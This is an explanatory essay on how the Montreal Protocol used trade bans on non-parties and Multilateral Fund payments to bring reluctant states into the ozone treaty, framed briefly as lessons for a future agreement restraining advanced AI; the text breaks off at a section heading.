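# Payments and trade bans in the Montreal Protocol, and what they suggest for an AI agreement

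## What did the ozone treaty require, and why might a country have stayed out?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer phases out chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments concluded the treaty in September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989. Every state and the European Union have since ratified it, making 198 parties, according to the *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. According to the 2022 scientific assessment co-sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere,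 if governments keep their present policies.

The ozone treaty came to pay developing countries' costs of complying, and it banned its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it. Anyone who wants an agreement to restrain advanced AI has to consider states that would rather leave the restraint to others, and the ozone treaty is a rare case in which such states joined.

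### The chemicals and the damage

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, did most of the damage to the ozone layer. General Motors found in 1929 that they carried heat well, and manufacturers went on to use them in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays, and to blow plastic foam, clean electronics and degrease metal. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable and chemically stable, a combination that was hard to match. Halons, a related family of chemicals, were used to put out fires. By 1987, American industry alone used a third of the world's CFCs and depended on them to run more than $128 billion of installed equipment, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

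In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs threaten the ozone layer because they are so stable. They don't break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine starts a chain of reactions that destroys ozone. Bromine, which halons carry, also destroys it. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, explains that the loss is worst over Antarctica because a seasonal ring of wind traps frigid air there. Clouds form in the cold, and reactions involving the cloud particles let the chlorine and bromine destroy ozone, producing the "ozone hole" that opens every year.

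Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. A 1 per cent loss of ozone increases the amount reaching the ground by 1 to 2 per cent, which the OECD estimates causes 100,000 to 150,000 extra cases of cataracts worldwide each year. The added radiation also causes more skin cancers and harms crops and the marine food chain.

### Free riding and leakage

Economists call the ozone layer a public good because nobody can exclude anyone else from its protection, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for others. A tonne of CFCs does the same harm wherever it is released, so no country can protect the ozone above it on its own.

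Suppose a country has a refrigerator factory that uses CFCs as coolant. Giving them up is expensive. DeSombre (2000) reports in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs. If every other country gives up CFCs and this one does not, its people still get nearly all of the protection, and its factory keeps the cheap coolant. This is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the cost. If enough governments do this, the ozone layer keeps thinning even though all of them would prefer that it didn't.

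In a country that has joined an agreement, CFCs become scarce and expensive. A refrigerator manufacturer there can move production to a country that has not joined and ship the refrigerators back, or stay and lose sales to a foreign rival. Either way, the restricted activity moves outside the agreement. This is called leakage, and it means the member country loses production with little or no benefit to the atmosphere. A free rider may simply continue as before, but leakage increases use outside the agreement because members restrict theirs. Each government that joins can therefore make staying out slightly more profitable for the rest.

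The OECD calls this industrial relocation, and names its prevention, together with universal participation, as a purpose of the treaty's trade measures.

### From Vienna to Montreal

Talks on an international agreement began in 1981 and went slowly. The United States, which had banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, proposed controlling them one use at a time, starting with aerosols. The European Community preferred to limit production capacity. This dispute was still unsettled when governments agreed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, and the Convention set no limits. It committed governments to share research and take unspecified "appropriate" measures, and it set out how they could add binding protocols later.

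Two months later, British scientists announced the ozone hole over Antarctica. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, said that alternatives to the main CFCs could be on sale in volume within five years, given appropriate incentives. DeSombre notes that DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes at the start of the decade and resumed only in 1986, once international controls looked likely, and so rejects the idea that ready substitutes made the treaty easy. A government weighing the treaty in 1987 did not know what compliance would cost.

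The Protocol of September 1987 limited the use of eight chemicals, five CFCs and three halons, but did not yet ban them. Each party had to freeze its CFC use at the 1986 level and then cut it to 80 per cent of that level. The original text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), set the final limit at 50 per cent from 1 July 1998. Parties only had to freeze halons at 1986 levels, by 1993.

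These limits applied both to production and to "consumption", which has a special meaning in the treaty:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports 20 and exports 50 has a consumption of 70 tonnes. Governments can work this out from factory and customs records, without measuring leaks from individual air conditioners. Production excludes any amount that a country destroys by approved methods, turns entirely into other chemicals, or recycles. The treaty also weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys and applies the limit to the group as a whole, so a country could start by cutting whichever CFC was easiest to replace. Negotiators had argued over whether to limit production or consumption. The OECD explains that they settled on both so that no region would gain an undue commercial advantage.

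Article 1 of the Protocol excludes chemicals inside finished products from its definition of "controlled substances", the treaty's term for the chemicals on its lists. If a member closes its refrigerator factory and imports the same refrigerators with CFCs inside, its consumption as the treaty counts it falls, so a limit on consumption does not by itself prevent this kind of leakage.

### Easier terms for developing countries

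Article 5 of the treaty gave a separate timetable to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person per year. These Article 5 countries could delay their obligations for ten years and increase their use in the meantime, provided they stayed under the threshold. Their first scheduled limit on CFCs was a freeze at the 1995–97 level, which began in July 1999, and a full phase-out was due by 2010.

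The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person left the most populous countries a great deal of room. It allowed a country of a billion people 300,000 tonnes a year, while all the Article 5 countries together used only around 200,000 tonnes in 1997, according to a World Bank figure cited by the OECD.

The treaty let existing producers exceed their own limits, at first by up to 10 per cent of their 1986 output, to keep these countries supplied without encouraging anyone to build new CFC plants. The same allowance covered production that moved from one party to another as plants closed. Negotiators thought the arrangement would do little harm to the ozone layer, since Article 5 countries were low users by definition.

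The delay had drawbacks, including for the countries it was meant to help. It split the world market between old technology and new. In 1997 African governments complained that imports such as used refrigerators were prolonging their dependence on CFCs and would leave them with the costs of adjustment later. DeSombre points out that because the freeze level was based on recent use, a country that consumed more in the mid-1990s received a higher allowance.

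### Adjustments and amendments

Governments can change the Protocol in two ways, and the difference matters a good deal to a state deciding whether to join.

An *adjustment* changes the timetable for chemicals already on the list. It needs the support of two thirds of the parties, and it binds all of them, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notification. In practice, the parties have decided by consensus. An *amendment* adds new chemicals or new articles. It takes effect only after enough parties, typically twenty, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. A state that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals in that amendment, even if it has joined the Protocol itself.

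The Copenhagen meeting of 1992 produced both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments bound every party from 22 September 1993, the date given in the third edition of the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. By September 1997, only 72 of the Protocol's 163 parties had ratified the amendment.

Much of the tightening came by adjustment. The 50 per cent cut in CFCs became a complete phase-out for richer parties from the start of 1996, and halons went from a freeze to zero from the start of 1994, apart from uses that the parties agree are essential. A government that ratified in 1988 expecting to halve its CFCs ended up obliged to stop altogether, without ratifying anything further. DeSombre notes that the two-thirds majority needed for an adjustment at first also had to represent at least half of total consumption. This gave weight to the heavy users and must have looked unattractive to countries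 outside the treaty. The London meeting of 1990 replaced that test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, so that neither group could impose a new timetable on the other.

There have been five amendments:

- **London, 1990:** ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, along with the fund for developing countries.
- **Copenhagen, 1992:** methyl bromide (a pesticide), HBFCs, and HCFCs, which industry was using as substitutes for CFCs.
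- **Montreal, 1997:** a licensing system for imports and exports.
- **Beijing, 1999:** bromochloromethane, and further controls on HCFCs.
- **Kigali, 2016:** HFCs, which replaced the earlier chemicals and do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By October 2026, 175 parties had ratified this one, on the count in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### The case for staying out

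A large developing country in the late 1980s had reasons to stay out of the treaty. It used hardly any CFCs per person, and most countries like it produced almost none. Northern industry had caused the problem, and most of the concern about it was in the North too. For a poor government, the ozone layer was a fairly low priority. Such a country also wanted CFCs as it began to industrialise, because refrigerators are among the first things people buy as their incomes rise. CFCs were a cheap, safe refrigerant, and rich countries had used them freely for half a century.

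Those countries expected their use to climb steeply. By one estimate from the time, which DeSombre takes from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, India and China alone would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. The rich countries therefore could not solve the problem on their own for long, and the developing countries that expected the most growth had the most to give up by joining.

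The grace period partly addressed this by letting a developing country join without having to make cuts for a decade. But it only postponed the expense, and the 1987 text acknowledged that these countries would need money and technology without settling how they would get either. DeSombre judges that the extra time was not enough to persuade most of them to join. Those that stayed out would still benefit from whatever ozone protection the others achieved.

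Yet all of them joined, and two instruments might explain why. The first is the trade ban. The 1987 text barred parties from trading the controlled substances, and some products containing them, with non-parties. The second is the side payment, which is money or technology that leaves a country no worse off for joining. From 1990, side payments were made through the Multilateral Fund, in which richer parties pay Article 5 countries' extra costs of complying.

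## What did the trade bans forbid?

The bans are in Article 4 of the Protocol, which deals only with non-parties. A party that breaks the rules can lose trading rights too, but under a separate procedure.

Governments have amended Article 4 several times, and they made the most important changes at their 1990 meeting in London. The table compares the 1987 wording with the amended wording, both of which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes under the title *Article 4*.

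| Trade with non-parties | 1987 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Importing the chemicals | All parties must ban it within a year of the Protocol's start, so by January 1990 | Same date for the original CFCs and halons, with later dates for added chemicals |
| Exporting the chemicals | Article 5 parties must stop from 1 January 1993 | All parties must stop from 1 January 1993, with later dates for added chemicals |
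| Importing products that contain them | Parties must draw up a list within three years, then ban the listed products | Same, with further lists to follow for some added chemicals |
| Importing products made with them but not containing them | Parties must decide within five years whether a ban is feasible | Same, with further decisions to follow for some added chemicals |
| Exporting technology to make or use them | Parties must "discourage" it | Parties must discourage it "to the fullest practicable extent" |
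| Exemption for non-parties that comply | Covers imports from them | Covers imports from them and exports to them |

### The chemicals

The import ban hurt producers in countries outside the treaty. From 1990 they could not sell CFCs to anyone inside it, so a company had nothing to gain by moving a CFC plant to one of those countries and shipping the output back.

Most countries outside the treaty made no CFCs, so the export ban mattered more to them than the bans on imports. The OECD points out that a non-party would lose its whole supply, while a party could phase the chemicals out in stages. A developing country would get the ten-year delay if it joined, but if it stayed out, after 1992 it would have to make its own CFCs or find another non-party willing to sell them.

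The 1987 export ban covered only Article 5 parties, although the rich countries made most of the world's CFCs. This was probably because a separate rule discouraged rich countries from exporting to non-parties. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, from 1 January 1993 a party could no longer subtract those exports when it calculated its consumption, so they counted toward its limit.

The country in the earlier example made 100 tonnes of CFCs, imported 20 and exported 50, for a consumption of 70 tonnes. Suppose that 30 of the exported tonnes go to non-parties. From 1993 the country can subtract only the other 20:

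100 + 20 − 20 = 100

The country's official consumption has gone up from 70 tonnes to 100, although nobody there is using any more CFCs. If its limit is 80 tonnes, it is now 20 over. To get back under the limit, it can cut its own use, give up some of the foreign sales, or persuade its customers to join the treaty. If they all join, the figure goes back to 70. According to the OECD, the rule was meant to give exporting countries a reason to recruit their customers.

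The rule would have had little effect on an Article 5 party, which faced no scheduled limit on CFCs until 1999 and could easily have accepted a few extra tonnes in its recorded total. That would explain why negotiators chose an outright ban for those countries instead.

The London Amendment then banned every country that ratified it from exporting to non-parties, starting on the day the counting rule took effect. The counting rule is still in UNEP's current version of Article 3, but it must have had most of its effect before 1993, when exporters knew it was coming. The outright ban gave exporters an even stronger reason to persuade their customers to join. They could no longer sell to countries that stayed out, but they could keep selling to developing countries that joined, because the treaty let producers make extra CFCs for them. The OECD lists the counting rule among the reasons countries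 joined, though it gives no example of a supplier persuading a particular customer.

### Products that contain CFCs

Paragraph 3 of Article 4 covered finished goods, such as refrigerators, from non-parties, because the treaty's limits on consumption do not count the CFCs inside those goods.

The parties first had to agree which products to ban. A working group met in Nairobi in December 1990 and started from a very long list that included vending machines, car dashboards, aeroplanes, perfume and bicycle horns. UNEP's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1990) records the group's advice to choose products by the quantity of CFCs and halons traded in them, and by how easily inspectors could identify the product and detect the chemical.

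The final list, UNEP's *Annex D* (1991), has six categories:

- air conditioners for cars and trucks
- refrigerators, freezers, other air conditioners and similar equipment
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which are ingredients for making plastics and foams

Annex D took effect in May 1992. Parties that had not objected to it had one year from then to ban these imports. People moving house could still bring their old refrigerator.

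Even this short list was hard to enforce. The parties left Annex D's column for customs codes blank. American guidance, which FindLaw reproduces, suggests some codes, but only as a starting point, because officials would still have to check whether the goods contained CFCs. Vehicle air conditioners had no code of their own.

The bans also did not cover equipment shipped without CFCs. The working group concluded that a product with no CFCs when it crossed the border was not a product "containing" them, and that restricting it would mean changing the Protocol. A manufacturer in a non-party could therefore export air conditioners without refrigerant and leave the buyer to fill them. This was harder with refrigerators, because the insulating foam in their walls often contained CFCs as well, and Annex D covers foam.

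The parties never drew up the equivalent lists for chemicals added later. The OECD explains that those chemicals were due to disappear before any product ban could start. The main producers had also joined by then, so the lists would have taken more effort than they were worth.

### Products made with CFCs

Many factories used CFCs in ways that left little or none in the finished product. Electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with them, and food companies used them for flash-freezing. Paragraph 4 did not ban imports of such goods from non-parties, but it committed the parties to decide within five years whether a ban would be feasible.

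The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a body of outside experts, advised against it in 1993. UNEP's *Report of the Ninth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1993) records the reasons given by the panel's co-chair, Stephen Andersen. Many of the products carried no trace of the chemicals, and others carried traces that were very difficult to find. The best method was gas chromatography, a laboratory technique that separates a sample into its component chemicals, but using it at borders would raise many administrative, technical and regulatory problems.

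If inspectors cannot tell which goods are banned, they must either let everything through or stop clean goods too. The ban also had little left to achieve. Andersen added that the phase-out might be finished before any detection system worked, and that almost every country that could export such goods had already ratified. According to the OECD's summary, the panel concluded that the cost of detecting such tiny amounts greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer.

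The parties accepted this in Bangkok later that year. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they agreed that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to look at the question again at regular intervals.

So this ban never happened, but it could still have influenced exporters. From September 1987 until late 1993, an electronics company in a non-party did not know whether it could keep selling to the United States and Europe. Because factories run for many years, anyone planning one in 1989 had to consider what those markets might refuse in 1995. A company that waited to find out risked having to refit its production lines in a hurry. The OECD argues that the treaty sent a very strong signal that export industries using these chemicals could not survive in a country that stayed out. Its main example is South Korea, which had a large electronics industry.

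This argument may be weaker than it seems, for two reasons. First, an exporter who followed the negotiations closely had grounds to doubt the threat as early as December 1990, when the UNEP working group heard that such restrictions might be hard to justify under world trade rules if nobody could show how a product was made. Second, a company could avoid the product bans even if its government did nothing, because they applied to goods containing CFCs, and a CFC-free refrigerator from a non-party could still be imported. The working group discussed the incentives both for countries to join and for companies in non-parties to stop using CFCs. When those companies stop using CFCs, it helps the ozone layer but also takes some of the pressure off their governments to ratify.

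Andersen remarked that nearly all the potential exporters had already joined. We would expect this if the threat of trade bans had worked, but also if they had joined for the money that the richer parties began to offer in the same period.

### Technology and subsidies

A country with a large enough home market could also get around the import and export bans by making its own CFCs and selling them domestically. The OECD says that for some countries in this position, the trade restrictions were not a sufficient reason to join.

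Paragraphs 5 and 6 of Article 4 were meant to make this harder. Under paragraph 5, parties discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for producing and using the chemicals. Under paragraph 6, they refrain from giving new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them. Equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing alternatives, is exempt from both.

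Paragraphs 5 and 6 are the weakest parts of the article. Paragraph 5 asks parties to discourage exports, not ban them, and paragraph 6 covers only new government support. A private company could still sell a CFC plant to a non-party at the full commercial price if its government did not stop it. Parties were also slow to act on these paragraphs. At the December 1990 meeting, most of those present had banned imports of the chemicals or were taking steps to do so, but only a few told the UNEP working group that they had implemented paragraphs 5 and 6, and others reported difficulties.

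### Complying without joining

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets a country avoid the bans without joining the treaty. The country must comply fully with the treaty's limits and with the article itself, and submit data to prove it. The parties then decide at one of their meetings whether it qualifies.

Colombia was the first to benefit. It had not yet become a party in 1992, but it was keeping to the limits and had reported its data, so UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted it from 1 January 1993 until its membership took effect. The export ban was only weeks away, so the parties also made a general offer at the same meeting. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* let any non-party that declared its compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993 keep buying the chemicals until the parties made a final decision at their next meeting.

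Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that the committee responsible had considered data from 22 applicant states and accepted 13.

Paragraph 8 exempted a country that refused to sign if it acted as the treaty required, which suggests that the bans were meant to change what countries did rather than to collect signatures. An exempt country also had to comply with Article 4, which meant applying the same trade bans to other non-parties, so CFCs could not flow in and out of the treaty area through it.

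For a developing country, though, the exemption was usually worse than membership. Paragraph 8 refers to the limits in Article 2 but not to the ten-year delay in Article 5, so on its face a poor non-party had to meet the rich countries' timetable to qualify. It also could not claim money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays only parties. A government willing to comply therefore had little reason not to join.

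According to the OECD, the bans were meant first to get every country to participate and, to the extent that this failed, to stop production and use from moving to the countries that stayed out. The export ban mainly served the first purpose, since it made staying out more difficult. The import bans served both, because they took customers away from non-parties and made it pointless for a company to move to a non-party and sell back to its old market.

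According to the OECD, very few companies are known to have moved to escape the controls. This is weaker evidence that the bans worked than it seems, because nearly every country joined within a few years and companies soon had hardly anywhere to go. As more countries joined, the bans also put more pressure on countries outside the treaty, which had fewer partners left to trade with. The tipping-point model discussed later is based on this effect.

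### How a party becomes a non-party

Under paragraph 9, a party to the Protocol counts as a non-party for the chemicals in any amendment it has not ratified. According to the OECD, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol in 1997, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment, which covered carbon tetrachloride. The other 47 were therefore non-parties for that chemical, though they were still parties for the original CFCs.

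This lets the parties use the same threat each time they add a chemical, without expelling anyone. It can also raise difficult legal questions. The Copenhagen Amendment limited the consumption of HCFCs, and the Beijing Amendment limited their production and banned trade in them with non-parties from 1 January 2004. It was unclear whether a country that had ratified Copenhagen but not Beijing was a non-party for HCFCs, and a paper that UNEP circulated for the parties' 2003 meeting refers to four competing legal interpretations.

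In *Decision XV/3*, published by UNEP, the parties agreed that a developed country would count as a non-party unless it accepted both amendments. It could get a temporary reprieve if, by 31 March 2004, it had said it intended to ratify the Beijing Amendment, certified that it was complying with the earlier rules and submitted its data. Article 5 countries would not count as non-parties until 2016, when their HCFC limits were due to begin. When the parties later brought those limits forward to 2013, they cancelled this concession in another decision published by UNEP.

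Several countries then needed the paragraph 8 exemption. According to UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*, the parties exempted Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan in 2005, and Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua in 2012, just before the new date for developing countries. All of them had been slow to ratify the Beijing Amendment, and the exemption gave them more time to do so.

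The bans apply only to trade with non-parties, so they have no effect once every country has ratified. WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* dates this to 2009 for the Protocol and 2014 for its first four amendments, and adds that the Kigali Amendment has made the provisions relevant again. In October 2026, 23 parties to the Protocol had not yet joined Kigali. The amendment's ban on HFC trade with non-parties starts on 1 January 2033, so they still have some time to join.

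### Did the bans break world trade law?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) has set the main rules for trade in goods since the 1940s and has been part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law since 1995. On its face, Article 4 of the Protocol breaks several of those rules. GATT's Article I requires each member to treat every other member's goods as well as it treats the same goods from any other country. Article XI forbids bans on imports and exports, with a few exceptions. Article XIII requires any restriction to apply to all countries alike.

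Suppose France buys carbon tetrachloride from Japan but refuses to buy the same chemical from a country that has not ratified the London Amendment. If that country belongs to the WTO, it can complain that France is discriminating against it and that import bans are illegal even when they don't discriminate.

France's defence would be Article XX, which contains GATT's general exceptions. They allow measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the government also restricts domestic production or consumption. Protecting the ozone layer fits both descriptions, and the Protocol restricts domestic production.

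But Article XX also rules out "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail. Paragraph 8 helps because it lets a country that complies escape the bans whether or not it has joined. The OECD notes that any discrimination is therefore not based on treaty membership as such. France could say it was treating the two suppliers differently because one country controlled the chemical and the other did not.

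It could have been harder to show that the bans were "necessary". GATT panels had held that a trade restriction is not necessary if the government could reasonably use another measure that conflicts less with the trade rules. A country challenging the bans might have argued that the rich countries could have paid everyone to join instead of restricting trade. A panel would then have had to decide whether payments alone would have been enough, and economists and historians still disagree about this.

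The ban that the parties gave up in 1993 would have been the hardest to defend, because it was contested in trade law whether governments could treat identical products differently based on how they were made. A circuit board cleaned with CFCs, for example, is physically the same as one cleaned with water.

In December 1990 the UNEP working group concluded that the bans on trading the chemicals did not appear to conflict with GATT. It found no specific conflict with the product bans either, but warned that problems might arise when governments put them into practice. These were the opinions of the countries that had written the bans, and they would not have bound a trade panel.

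When the OECD reviewed the record in 1997, no country had brought a formal trade dispute over the Protocol, so no panel had needed to rule on the bans. By then only 24 states, with about 120 million people in total, were still outside the Protocol, and none produced or consumed significant amounts of the chemicals. Many were newly formed or at war. A government with a grievance could apply for an exemption or join the Protocol instead, and it also had to consider how it would look to attack a treaty that almost every other government had ratified.

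## What did the Multilateral Fund pay for, and who paid?

In the 1987 treaty, the parties agreed only to "facilitate" developing countries' access to substitutes and to the aid and credit needed to buy them. Governments could request technical assistance by writing to the treaty's secretariat. At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties recognised an urgent need for something firmer and appointed a working group to design it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) records the group's cautious instructions, which were to propose funding arrangements that "do not exclude the possibility of an international Fund".

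### The bargain in London

At the time of the London meeting in 1990, most of the large developing countries were still outside the treaty, which gave them some leverage. They wanted the treaty itself to guarantee the funding. Joining meant accepting permanent obligations that other governments could tighten by a vote, and they had little reason to do that in return for aid that donors could withdraw in a bad year.

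The donors worried about the cost, and even more about the precedent. DeSombre reports that the United States at first opposed a fund because it feared that developing countries would expect similar funds for every other environmental problem. Climate change was an obvious candidate and would cost far more.

The London Amendment gave each side some of what it wanted. A new Article 10 required the parties to set up a Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries, meaning the extra cost of complying rather than carrying on as before. Contributions had to come on top of other aid, so donors were not supposed to relabel money already promised for roads or schools. For the donors' benefit, the amendment presented ozone as a special case whose cost could be estimated. The amended preamble describes the funds needed as "predictable" and ozone depletion as "scientifically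 established", and the last paragraph of Article 10 states that the arrangement is without prejudice to any future arrangements on other environmental issues.

The disclaimer did not work. According to DeSombre, every major global environmental agreement negotiated since then has included aid for developing countries' incremental costs.

Article 5 contains the guarantee for developing countries. Paragraph 5 acknowledges that their capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. Under paragraph 6, a country that has taken "all practicable steps" but still cannot meet a limit because the money or technology was inadequate can notify the secretariat. The parties then decide what to do at their next meeting, and until they do, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country over that limit.

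The clause does not give a poor country the right to stop complying when the money runs out, because the other parties judge its case. If they cannot reach consensus, the decision needs a majority of the developed countries and a majority of the developing ones. But the clause does give the country a respectable defence, and it makes underpaying riskier for donors. DeSombre treats a similar clause in the 1992 biodiversity convention as going further than the ozone treaty, although the London text already contained most of it.

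The promise on technology was weaker. Article 10A requires each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best substitutes reach Article 5 countries quickly and on "fair and most favourable conditions". Private companies owned most of the relevant patents, so governments could not simply give them away. The Fund could pay the companies, since its list of eligible costs includes patents, designs and extra royalties.

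The amendment did not come into force until August 1992, but the parties had already set up an interim fund by an ordinary decision. It started in January 1991, and two years later they moved its remaining money into the permanent fund.

### Working out an incremental cost

The Fund has approved more than 10,000 projects, and many of them paid for changes to a factory. The figures below are made up. Suppose a factory in an Article 5 country makes 100,000 refrigerators a year and uses 80 tonnes of CFCs, partly as coolant and partly to blow the insulating foam. A company from a rich country owns 15 per cent of the factory.

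| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New foam and coolant-charging machinery | $900,000 |
| Less the part of that price that buys extra capacity | −$100,000 |
| Licences, retraining and trials | $100,000 |
| Dearer materials, at $2 a refrigerator for one year | $200,000 |
| Less savings from reduced waste, at $1 a refrigerator for one year | −$100,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$1,000,000** |
| Less 15 per cent for foreign ownership | −$150,000 |
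| **Grant** | **$850,000** |

The owner gets no money for the extra capacity because the treaty did not require the owner to add it. The Fund stops paying the operating costs after a year because it covers them only for a transition period, which its governing body, the Executive Committee, sets for each industry. After that, the factory or its customers pay for the more expensive materials.

If the new process saved the factory $500,000 a year, the machinery would pay for itself in less than two years. In such a case, the rules of the early 1990s let the Committee offer a very cheap loan instead of a grant.

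The foreign-ownership deduction presumably exists because donors did not want to subsidise their own multinationals. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel cannot look up the owners of every factory when it forecasts the Fund's needs, so it takes 15 per cent off all manufacturing projects. Its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) still uses this figure, and the panel defended it to delegates that July as a reasonable assumption carried over from the past.

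Dividing the grant by the CFCs eliminated gives about $10.60 per kilogram. The Committee uses this measure to compare projects and sets thresholds for each industry, with higher thresholds for small firms in some industries. The 1993 rules gave priority to projects that removed the most chemicals for the money, but also to a broad spread of countries and to projects that others could copy.

The Multilateral Fund pays for more than refrigerator factories. A country that makes CFCs can claim for closing a plant early or for building one that makes substitutes. Owners of equipment can claim for replacing it before it wears out. The Fund also pays for recycling schemes, surveys of each country's chemical use, training, and the government offices that run the phase-out.

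These other costs matter most in small countries. An island state may have no factory to convert, but it still needs an import-licensing system, customs officers who can enforce it and technicians who can handle the new refrigerants. These cost much the same whether the country imports ten tonnes a year or a thousand, so a payment per kilogram may not cover them. Cuba, Samoa and the Cook Islands raised this problem at the July 2026 talks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

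By October 2026 the Committee had approved first-stage plans for reducing HFCs in 91 countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, these totaled $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million per country on average.

### Who decides

The Executive Committee has fourteen members, seven from Article 5 countries and seven from the rest. Each group picks its own members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. The Committee decides by consensus if it can. If it has to vote, a decision needs two thirds of those voting and a majority within each group, the same double majority the parties use for adjustments.

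If all fourteen members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four of the seven donors and four of the seven recipients. Donors therefore cannot impose conditions that most recipients on the Committee reject, and recipients cannot award themselves money unless most of the donors agree. DeSombre says votes are unlikely in practice, but thinks the rule helped persuade both sides that the other would not control the Fund. The arrangement is an unusual concession by the donors, who provide the money but get only half the seats.

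The Committee works under the full meeting of the parties, which sets the overall budget. The Committee does not run projects itself. Originally, the World Bank managed the investment projects, the UN Development Programme handled feasibility studies and technical assistance, and UNEP gathered data, shared information and promoted the treaty. The UN Industrial Development Organization now runs projects too.

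A country that wanted money first drew up a programme describing which chemicals it used, who used them and how it planned to stop. It then developed projects with one of the agencies. Under the 1993 rules, any project costing more than $500,000 went to the Committee, but the agency could approve smaller ones within a work programme the Committee had accepted. The recipient's government had to agree to every project.

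The rules also restricted grants to Article 5 countries that were complying with the Protocol. The London clause let recipients say that they would comply only if the money came, so each side's promise depended on the other's. In the early 1990s compliance required little of these countries, because they did not yet have to cut anything. Their main duty was to report data, and many failed to do even that. In 1994 the parties decided that a country would lose its Article 5 privileges if it had not reported its baseline consumption within a year of the Committee accepting its programme.

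### Who pays

Every party outside the Article 5 group owes a contribution. The parties divide the total using the UN scale of assessments, which divides the UN's own budget among its members largely by national income, so they did not have to negotiate each country's share from scratch. Article 10 encourages Article 5 parties to contribute but does not oblige them to. Russia counts as a developed country under the treaty, so it owed money to the Fund and could not claim any. It later got help from a different fund.

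A donor can spend up to 20 per cent of its contribution on projects it arranges directly with a developing country. A donor that owes $10 million, for example, can put $2 million into such projects and pay the other $8 million to the Fund. The projects must pay for agreed incremental costs, relate strictly to compliance and provide additional resources. The Committee checks them every year because a donor might otherwise count ordinary export promotion as ozone aid.

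DeSombre notes that much of the Fund's spending goes to companies in developed countries for equipment, chemicals and expertise, so some of the donors' money went back to their own industries. This probably made the Fund easier for donor governments to defend at home. It also gave the makers of substitutes a reason to want more countries in the treaty.

### Paying countries that were still expanding

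One criticism is that the Fund rewarded Article 5 countries for using more CFCs before their limits began. The grace period already gave them reasons to do this, and the Fund added another because donors would eventually pay to convert whatever those countries had built.

Some big producers did expand. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. DeSombre calls this legal but contrary to the spirit of the rules. The Committee stopped funding such cases by requiring a country to show that its overall consumption of a chemical was falling before the Fund would pay to close or convert a plant. The Committee also refused to pay for closing or converting any plant built after August 1995, so a government that built one would have to bear that cost itself.

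These rules removed most of the incentive to build plants to get the grant, but they could not undo the earlier expansion or the bargaining power that came with it. By 1999, China made 90 per cent of the world's halons, mostly because the rich countries had stopped making them. That same year, during negotiations over a new round of funding, Malaysia indicated it would have to delay its planned CFC phase-out until more money was available.

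### Inflated claims

A factory owner knows better than the Fund's committee in Montreal what a conversion will cost, and has an incentive to overstate it. The agencies that prepare projects are also paid to run them, so they have little reason to argue for a lower estimate.

At its third meeting, in 1991, the Committee rejected every work programme the agencies had submitted, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. This shocked the agencies, according to DeSombre, and they coordinated better afterwards. The Fund's secretariat began returning weak proposals for revision before the Committee saw them. The rules on double-counting and savings gave it grounds to do so.

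Reviews like these can catch an inflated price quote for a foam machine, but it is much harder to establish what the owner would have done without the grant. If the old machinery was about to wear out, the factory would have had to replace it anyway, and much of the cost was not incremental. DeSombre raises the same worry about governments, which may put off steps they would otherwise have taken themselves if they expect others to fund them. It is hard to estimate how much the Fund has overpaid for this reason, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants.

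### Slow spending

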